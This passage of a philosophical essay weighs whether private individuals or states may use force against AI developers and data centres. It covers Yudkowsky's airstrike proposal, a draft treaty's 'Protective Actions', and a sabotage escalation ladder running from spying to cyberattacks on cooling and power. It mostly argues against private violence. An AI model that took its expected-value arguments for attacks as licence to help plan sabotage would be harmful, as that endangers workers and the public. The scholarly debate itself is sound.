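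John Locke's explanation, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), is that people judge badly in their own cases. Without a government, he thought, everyone would have the right to punish wrongdoers, but self-love would make people favour themselves and their friends, and anger would make them punish too harshly. They therefore hand the right over to a common judge. Locke keeps an exception for emergencies. I may kill a thief who attacks me on the road for my coat, because the law cannot arrive in time and could not give me back my life, but if he has already stolen everything I own, I must appeal to the law.

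A man who fears that AI will kill him is a judge in his own case, and so is a developer who decides that his own system is safe. The developer also has money at stake. Locke's reasoning therefore supports independent inspection of the developer as much as it supports disarming the man who fears him.

Unlike Locke's argument, Immanuel Kant's keeps its full force against an unusually fair-minded vigilante. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argues that even good people would disagree about what rights require, and that without a public authority each would have to live under whatever the strongest thought right. Arthur Ripstein develops this in *Force and Freedom* (2009). On his reading, it is wrong for one person to be subject to another's private choice, even when the choice is good. A court differs from a vigilante because it acts on behalf of everyone, including the person who loses.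 On this view the Fairford protesters might have acted wrongly even if they were right about the war.

Kant allows a person to use force against an attacker but denies any right to rebel, although he thinks citizens should be free to criticise their rulers in print. Denying that right seems intolerable under a murderous government. Ripstein answers that a regime like Nazi Germany was a condition of organised violence rather than a defective state, so those who resisted it did not rebel against any lawful authority. Hoffmann's contrast with the French Resistance fits this answer well. The case of a state that is lawful in most respects and monstrous in one is harder. People who helped slaves escape in the United States before the Civil War broke the law, and hardly anyone now thinks that they wronged the slaveholders. A Kantian could say that no law can make a person into property. That seems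 right, but it lets the helpers judge for themselves that a law is void, and Kant did not want private individuals to make that sort of judgement.

Robert Nozick does not think private enforcement is wrong in itself. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he holds that nobody may punish a person without knowing that he is guilty, so people may forbid others to enforce justice against them by unreliable methods. If most people in a territory join one protective agency, the agency can stop outsiders from using such methods on its clients, which gives it something close to a monopoly. People may still use force in immediate self-defence, and the agency must compensate those it restricts, usually by protecting them too.

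This gives critics of a passive government their best argument. If a state forbids people to defend themselves against a danger, it owes them protection from it. But the state would meet this obligation by inspecting laboratories or restricting what they may build. Its failure to do so does not make a man who has learned about the danger from the internet a reliable judge of which developer to attack.

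In *Justifications, Powers, and Authority* (2008), the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn argues that a private person who pleads a justification at a criminal trial claims to have exercised a power that belongs to the public, at a time when no official was there to exercise it. A citizen's arrest is the clearest example. On his account, private people can borrow such a power only in an emergency, and they cannot borrow more than officials have. If the law allows a company to train an AI system, a police officer could not lawfully stop the training, so a passer-by could not either.

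Thorburn's account is less convincing about self-defence. Two castaways on an island with no government would surely have the right to defend themselves against each other, and a woman who resists a policeman trying to murder her does not seem to be acting on his authority. The account is more convincing about people who use force to protect strangers or enforce the law, which is mostly what anyone who attacks a developer to save humanity is doing.

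All these theories allow force in an emergency. Under any of them, a technician could cut the power against her employer's orders if she saw an AI system breaking into hospital computers and could not reach anyone in charge. They would not justify force by someone who had months to seek legal help.

### Whether officials have special protection

In *When All Else Fails* (2018), Jason Brennan argues that people may deceive, sabotage or attack government agents whenever they may do the same to civilians. Philosophers call this the moral parity thesis. On this view, if you may use force to stop a civilian from beating a helpless man to death, you may also use it to stop a policeman. A government may have the right to make and enforce laws, but Brennan sees no good argument that this includes a right to commit serious injustices without resistance. He applies the thesis to democracies as well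 as dictatorships.

The example of the policeman is persuasive. The main worry about allowing force against the police is that people will make mistakes, since an arrest can look like an assault to someone who arrives late. Brennan can accept that people need more evidence before using force against officers, because officers usually have reasons for what they do. The conditions for justified force would then be the same against officers and civilians, but it would be harder to know that they were met in the case of an officer.

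Under parity, the bombers had no special protection as government property, but the protesters would still have had to show that damaging them would save lives in Iraq. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament said in its own announcement that the B-52s went on to drop bombs there. Delaying a few flights might have saved somebody, but the air force could replace a damaged vehicle more easily than the protesters could reach another one.

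The parity thesis does even less to justify attacking an AI developer, because it removes a protection that officials are supposed to have and a private developer never had. The developer still has a civilian's ordinary protections, including the requirements that force be necessary and have some prospect of success. Brennan's view implies that a government licence does not make it permissible to endanger people. But a licence granted after a serious inspection is evidence that the danger is smaller than an outsider believes.

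Candice Delmas defends a broader range of resistance. *A Duty to Resist* (2018) argues that the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, can require people to disobey under unjust laws. Delmas thinks that resistance does not always have to be civil and that covert or evasive acts can sometimes be justified. Unlike Hoffmann's bargain, her view does not always require people who resist a grave injustice to accept punishment for it.

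Her appeal to rescue fits a slow catastrophe better than Hoffmann's rules do, because people can need rescuing for years. It would support an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement to publish failed safety tests, or a friend who hid the employee from the employer's investigators. These acts let other people judge the danger. A duty to rescue gives much weaker support for injuring anyone. I may have to ruin my shoes, and perhaps trespass on a neighbour's land, to save a drowning child, but it does not follow that I may cripple the neighbour.

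### A state that fails to regulate

The Fairford protesters were opposing their own government. If a government lets a company build a dangerous AI system, the company creates the danger and the government only fails to prevent it. This looks like the difference between pushing someone into a river and watching someone drown.

The comparison is too favourable to the government, which has a duty to protect its citizens and has told them to leave their protection to it. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby. The authorities had known of the danger and had not acted in time. Failing to regulate can therefore be a serious wrong in itself. The court's remedy was to order the state to pay compensation.

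The case for private force depends heavily on why the government has failed. It may not have noticed the danger, in which case citizens can tell it. It may have heard the evidence and decided, perhaps foolishly, that the benefits are worth the risk. Locke and Kant thought people needed a common judge to settle such disagreements, and citizens who lose the argument still have one. If officials have taken bribes, there is less reason to defer to their decision. Locke even says that a government can dissolve itself when the ruler abandons his office and nobody can enforce the existing laws. But this doesn't cover a failure to pass laws that some citizens would like, and he leaves the verdict to the people as a whole, whom he expects to put up with many mistakes first.

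Suppose the government knows that a system will almost certainly kill millions next month and protects its builders in return for money. Hoffmann's rule seems indefensible here. If only force against the people responsible would prevent the deaths, it is hard to believe that they are immune from it because their activity is legal. A Kantian might say that such a government has stopped being a state. Hoffmann could reply that judges have to write rules for people who wrongly think they are in this situation, and that they will always outnumber the people who really are. That is a good reason for a court to refuse the defence, but it does not show that someone who really was in this situation would be wrong to use force.

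Even in this extreme example, the government's failure justifies force only by removing alternatives to it. The failure does not make the developer more responsible for the threat, or make hurting him more likely to avert it. Where the authorities are slow or badly informed, as they are about AI in much of the world, most alternatives to force remain.

### Who may defend everyone

An attacker who fears AI is likely to say that he is defending humanity, though most of humanity has not asked him to. Jonathan Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervening* (2017) and David Clark's *Refusing Protection* both discuss defending people who do not want to be defended.

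Imagine that a gunman is about to kill a Quaker minister. A guard could save her by shooting him, but she is a pacifist and has told the guard never to kill anyone on her behalf. Many people think the guard should respect her wishes. The gunman may still be liable to be killed, and he could hardly complain if the guard fired. But the minister could, because the guard would be defending her rights in a way she had forbidden.

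The minister can refuse protection without agreeing to be shot. Somebody else might accept the risks of AI in the hope of a cure for her illness, and a developer does not obviously wrong her by imposing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Bowen and Goodrich's theory, a person who threatens a consenting victim can still be liable to defensive harm, since he may be acting impermissibly without wronging her. Most people who object to violence against developers are in the minister's position, since they have not agreed to die and would like a government to protect them.

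Consent is harder to settle for groups because their members disagree. If the gunman also threatens a man who begs for help, the minister cannot veto his rescue, even though saving him would save her too. By the same reasoning, a majority that rejected violence could not forbid the defence of a minority that wanted to be defended. An attacker might therefore claim to be defending only the people who would welcome his help, who would number 80 million even if they were just 1 per cent of eight billion people.

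But the attacker also endangers the people who refused. Recall the invented attack that would save four million expected lives overall, because a 2 per cent chance of removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction outweighs a 3 per cent chance of raising it to 15 per cent:

gain = 0.02 × 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 16,000,000

loss = 0.03 × 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 12,000,000

If he may count only the gains to the 1 per cent who want his help, the first figure falls to 160,000. The second does not fall in the same way, because people who refuse his protection have not agreed to let him put them in more danger. By this count he does far more harm than good. One might object that the other 99 per cent would be just as glad to survive, so their survival should count. But the minister might also be glad to be alive, and many people would still say that the guard could not use her survival to justify the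 shooting.

The attacker may have a better reply, that people refuse his protection only because they underestimate the danger and would thank him if they understood it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill says that a stranger may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, and the man is an adult in his right mind, Mill says the stranger should warn him and let him decide. The attacker's situation is closer to the second case, because experts do not agree that AI will cause a catastrophe and there is time to warn people.

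## Destroying another state's data centre: force used by governments

Some people who reject private violence against AI developers think governments should be ready to use force, even against other countries. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems and wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Theories that give a state a monopoly on force explain its authority within its own borders, but they do not obviously justify bombing a building in another country, particularly one that never agreed to the ban.

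### Three proposals

Yudkowsky's ban would apply to everyone, including armies, and to countries that refused to sign it. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use for AI training, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track sales of specialised chips. They would announce that they were prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional ones, and that governments should say plainly what they would fight over, because vagueness about this had helped to start both world wars.

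The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has since published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the coalition would also ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than developers had used for some models available in 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 that year, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the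 treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Under Article XII of the 2025 draft, a member may take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to try. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group. The actions range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents,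 as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but this is far from a joint ban.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. A country that tries can therefore expect others to sabotage its project. They call this standoff, which needs no treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage would escalate from spying to secret interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort to missiles, which they think would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree beforehand on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to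 distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a deterrent that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and might be enough to make countries restrain themselves. But the trigger is much looser than in the draft treaty, where Scher and colleagues require credible evidence of a prohibited activity. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so one government's fear or envy would be enough to prompt it.

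### Attacking before there is a threat

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan distinguishes pre-emptive force, which stops an imminent attack, from preventive force, which stops a more distant threat. The UN Charter lets states defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether it also allows pre-emptive force, but McMahan says preventive war is uncontroversially illegal. Scher and colleagues appeal to the Charter's right of self-defence and call the attacks they would allow pre-emptive. But training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and bombing an unfinished data centre is usually preventive.

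Preventive force can still be morally justified in principle, as it seemed to be for the kidnapper's captive. In McMahan's Paralysis Case, an old enemy plans to kill you next week, when an illness will have temporarily paralysed you. He has persuaded the police that you are delusional, and nobody else can protect you. McMahan thinks you may kill him now. Supporters of strikes on data centres could say they are in a similar position, since no world police force exists to protect them.

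The resemblance is weaker in other respects. The enemy in McMahan's case has said he will kill you and written out his plans. A government that builds a very powerful AI system presumably wants its own people to survive. It is risking other people's lives instead of trying to end them, so we need to know whether taking that risk is enough to make its leaders liable.

McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, gives some reason to think that imposing a risk could make someone liable to defensive harm. He imagines a man who is only considering whether to commit a murder. Suppose this raises the victim's risk of being murdered from almost nothing to 10 per cent, and nobody can intervene later. McMahan asks why the innocent person should have to bear that risk to spare the man who created it. Similar reasoning might apply to leaders who knowingly expose everyone to a 10 per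 cent chance of extinction for the sake of national power. It would be less convincing if the leaders reasonably believed that their project made the world safer.

But preventive wars seldom harm the leaders. They mainly kill soldiers who are still at their bases and may know nothing of any plan. If these soldiers are not liable, killing them requires a lesser-evil justification, and McMahan notes that the harm prevented is speculative while the deaths are virtually certain. He concludes that only preventing harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" could justify a preventive war on these grounds. Extinction is such a harm, so his argument is more permissive towards attacks on AI projects than towards almost any other preventive attack.

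Bombing a data centre is easier to justify than bombing a barracks, because the attacker wants to destroy machines and the strike would work just as well if the building were empty. Any deaths would be a side effect, and McMahan thinks that killing innocent people as a means requires a much greater benefit than killing them as a side effect. If the leaders are liable for the risk, it also seems fair for their project to lose its chips, although the taxpayers or shareholders who bought them would bear some of the cost.

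The evidence is the weakest part of the case for attacking a data centre. McMahan reports that many people would accept a preventive war if there is compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, defence would later be impossible or much harder, and peaceful means have failed or would fail. Nobody has compelling evidence that a particular training run will kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set conservative limits because the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will become dangerous. That is a good argument for a low limit on training, but it does not show that a project exceeding the limit is about to cause a catastrophe.

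A government that relies on a principle of preventive war must also be willing to let others use it. In 2003 the Bush administration defended the invasion of Iraq by citing Iraq's supposed weapons, its recent wars and its threats. Searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons after the invasion. McMahan notes that all three charges were true of the United States, and no American official thought that this gave Iraq a right to attack. The same test is awkward for AI, since most of the leading companies are American. If any state may bomb a data centre that it sincerely believes could end the world, the first buildings at risk would be in the United States.

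### Osirak

Yudkowsky cites Israel's attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor as a precedent. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, which Iraq had bought from France and was still building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence and said it could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then would spread radioactive material over the city.

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress. The Council noted that Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections, which the inspectors considered satisfactory. Israel had relied on its own judgement of Iraq's programme instead of the inspectors'. It had not joined the treaty and refused to let them assess its own nuclear programme, and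 the Council asked it to open its sites to inspection.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Many people now think Israel was right to attack the reactor because Iraq's ambitions were real, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a determined and hidden effort to get the bomb. If so, by destroying a reactor that inspectors were watching, Israel encouraged a programme that they could not see.

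An AI project would be harder to rebuild in secret, at least at first. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, few enough to hide. A strike could therefore give governments a few more years, and its value would depend on how they used that time.

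### Members and outsiders

Iraq had accepted inspections but had not agreed that other countries could bomb it. Members of the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would come close to agreeing to this, because they would promise not to treat a Protective Action that met the treaty's conditions as aggression, and not to retaliate. A member that secretly trained a forbidden system would therefore have little ground to complain that it had not been warned.

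Breaking the treaty would also be a wrong in itself. McMahan's *Comment on Striking First* describes a view in the just war tradition that a state may not go to war merely to avert a future threat, but may pursue that aim once its adversary has committed a wrong that independently justifies war. On McMahan's own account, as Thomas Hurka explains in *Liability and Just Cause* (2011), the wrong must be connected to the purpose of the force, so a country that had invaded its neighbour would not be liable to lose a data centre for that reason. Secret training would be connected in the right way, although not every breach would be serious enough to justify an attack.

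A state that never joined the treaty has broken no promise. It may also have had good reasons to stay out, since the draft gives the United States and China a veto over the coalition's decisions and denies outsiders the most useful chips. But refusing to join does not make it immune to force. The envious attacker never agreed that his victim could defend herself, and a country does not gain a right to endanger everyone else by declining to sign a treaty. The coalition would still have to show that the outsider was responsible for a grave danger, not merely that it had exceeded a limit other governments chose.

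Former members fall between these cases. The draft lets a state leave after twelve months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large collections of chips. After leaving, it remains a possible target if it tries to build superintelligence. That seems reasonable as a condition of leaving, but a later government might fairly object that its predecessor could not consent forever on its citizens' behalf.

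### The people in the building

A government's consent to an attack does not mean that the people who work for it have consented. The engineer who keeps the cooling system running has not agreed to be bombed, and she may not know what the chips are doing. Like the payroll clerk at an AI company, she probably contributes too little, and knows too little, to be liable to be killed. A scientist who directs a forbidden training run might be liable to greater harm, but a bomb could kill them both.

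The attacking state would need a lesser-evil justification for killing anyone who is not liable, and would owe the victim's family compensation. It would also have to choose the method that endangered the fewest people. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, believing the foreign experts would be away, but the raid killed a French technician and ten Iraqi soldiers.

Data centres offer attackers better options than reactors did. A cyberattack or a power cut might stop a training run without hurting anyone, although a power cut that also blacked out a hospital could kill people unconnected with AI. If only bombing would work, the attacker could telephone a warning an hour beforehand. The staff might use the hour to copy the partly trained system, but they could not carry away thousands of chips. The draft treaty requires states to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission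 requirements". Morality requires more, because a state should sometimes accept a less certain result to spare people who are not liable.

### What public authority adds

Yudkowsky distinguishes law from individual violence partly because a public rule can give people notice. Under the draft treaty, developers would know in advance what size of training run was illegal. This matters for liability as well as fairness, since a person who continues after a clear warning is more responsible for what follows.

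The rule can also give them a chance to comply or to show that they have been misunderstood. Under the draft, a member accused of a violation must reply within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. Inspectors can demand to see a suspected site on 24 hours' notice if the Executive Council agrees. If the building turns out to be a weather-forecasting centre, the inspection has prevented a disastrous bombing.

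Public authority can let others test the evidence and hold the attacker to account. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose that a state wanting to use preventive force should first present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council did not agree, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would investigate after the attack, and a state that had acted without good grounds would face penalties. This would give governments a reason not to exaggerate the threat. The proposal might work less well for AI, because the attack could destroy the evidence. Investigators could search Iraq for weapons, but they could not easily learn from a ruined data centre what its unfinished system would have done.

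The draft treaty is weaker on this point than Buchanan and Keohane's proposal. A member decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the review comes afterwards. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, and these are the members most able to carry out a strike. The kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe would often have no public review. They consider it an advantage that some cyberattacks leave few traces, but a state that can deny an attack cannot be held responsible for attacking the wrong target.

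A strike authorised by a perfect procedure would still have to meet the ordinary conditions on defensive force. If an inspection would settle the matter in time, a strike is unnecessary, whoever authorises it, and a vote cannot make a technician liable or a danger more probable. The draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. This is a sensible basis for stopping someone, but exceeding a limit on training does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, just as speeding does not prove that a driver is about to kill. Before killing anyone, a government would need evidence about the particular project.

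### The risk of war

Critics of Yudkowsky's article, including some who share his fear of AI, said that bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be suicidal. McMahan worries more generally that if states accept preventive war as legitimate, each will fear that its enemies are about to attack, and so will have more reason to attack first. A government that expected sabotage might hide its AI project, hurry to finish it, or strike countries that might interfere.

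Supporters answer that AI itself is the greater danger, and a calculation shows when this could be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill two billion people.

0.01 × 2,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 expected deaths

20,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0025

The strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point to save as many people as it would be expected to kill. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent, it would have to lower it by 1.25 points. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster could accept the strike at either level of risk, but someone who thinks the project adds one chance in a thousand of extinction should reject it at both. As with the Large Hadron Collider, reducing expected deaths would be only a minimum condition, and the gain must be compared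 with what sanctions and inspections would achieve.

The calculation is more favourable when the target has no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rule that governments enforced only against weak countries would be unfair, and it would leave alone the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

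Hendrycks and colleagues think that open threats and clear escalation steps would prevent misunderstandings, as they sometimes did during the Cold War. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether the standoff would be stable. The comparison with nuclear weapons seems doubtful. A nuclear power can see an attack and then retaliate, whereas a state that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to act before it was built, relying on intelligence about the progress of a secret project. It could easily strike too early, when the project was harmless, or too late.

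### Costs a government may impose at home

Within its own territory a government can usually stop a dangerous project without attacking anyone. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site. It is fair for the owners to bear the burden of preventing harm that their work could do to other people, and neither rule implies that they are criminals.

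Licensing goes further than inspection because a developer must get permission before training or releasing a system. Like safety tests for new medicines, it usually violates nobody's rights, though it may seem hard to defend on the responsibility account because it also burdens developers whose systems would never have hurt anyone. Victor Tadros argues in *Duty and Liability* (2012) that McMahan ties liability too closely to responsibility for a threat. If duties can make people liable too, a harmless developer might have to bear the burden of a test because he has a duty to help make his industry safe, just as careful drivers have to pass a driving test.

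Compulsory insurance makes developers set aside money before an accident, while they still can. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect their customers and charge reckless ones more. But no insurer could pay for a million deaths. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any reactor, but it caps the total they pay, so the public bears the rest of the risk. Insurance for AI companies could cover something like the break-in at Hugging Face, but catastrophic risks would require licensing as well.

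An injunction is a court order that can stop a project before it does any damage. An American judge considering a temporary injunction asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, how the order would affect each side, and what would serve the public interest. These questions largely overlap with those of necessity and proportionality, and the developer can answer them in court. Private plaintiffs may lack standing, as Wagner did, so a legislature would do better to let a regulator apply for injunctions.

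Closing a laboratory does much more harm and needs stronger evidence. It puts people out of work who may have done nothing wrong, and the public loses whatever the laboratory would have discovered. A regulator should therefore consider closing a single project before a whole company. A government can also help the employees. Scher and colleagues describe a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills to countries seeking nuclear weapons. If a company ignored a closure order, the police could cut off its electricity and arrest anyone who resisted, but they would have no reason to injure people who complied.

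Other parts of the draft treaty are harder to justify by liability. It would restrict research on better training methods, and officials might interview researchers and monitor where they work. A mathematician who finds a more efficient method does not threaten anyone by publishing it, and others might use it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without these restrictions, limits on chips would soon become useless. This is a lesser-evil argument, so the restrictions need to be narrow, and a government should compensate researchers who lose their livelihoods.

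### Whether states must already regulate

International law may already require governments to take some measures of this kind. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this has become a general principle of international law and that it affects how states must protect the right to life. If they are right, a state must regulate AI that might cause human extinction even though experts disagree about how likely that is.

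Their argument would make treaty membership less important, because a country that had joined no treaty on AI would still have a duty to control its developers. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact meaning of the precautionary principle is disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. It is also unclear how far a state's duty to protect life extends to people in other countries, who would be most of the victims of a worldwide catastrophe.

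Even if the duty exists, breaching it does not make a state a lawful target. When Turkey failed to protect the people living beside the Istanbul rubbish tip, the court ordered it to pay compensation. Other governments could respond to a failure to regulate AI with protests, lawsuits where a court has jurisdiction, or sanctions. The precautionary principle also applies to a government considering an air strike, because the strike could start a nuclear war, which would be a serious and irreversible harm too.
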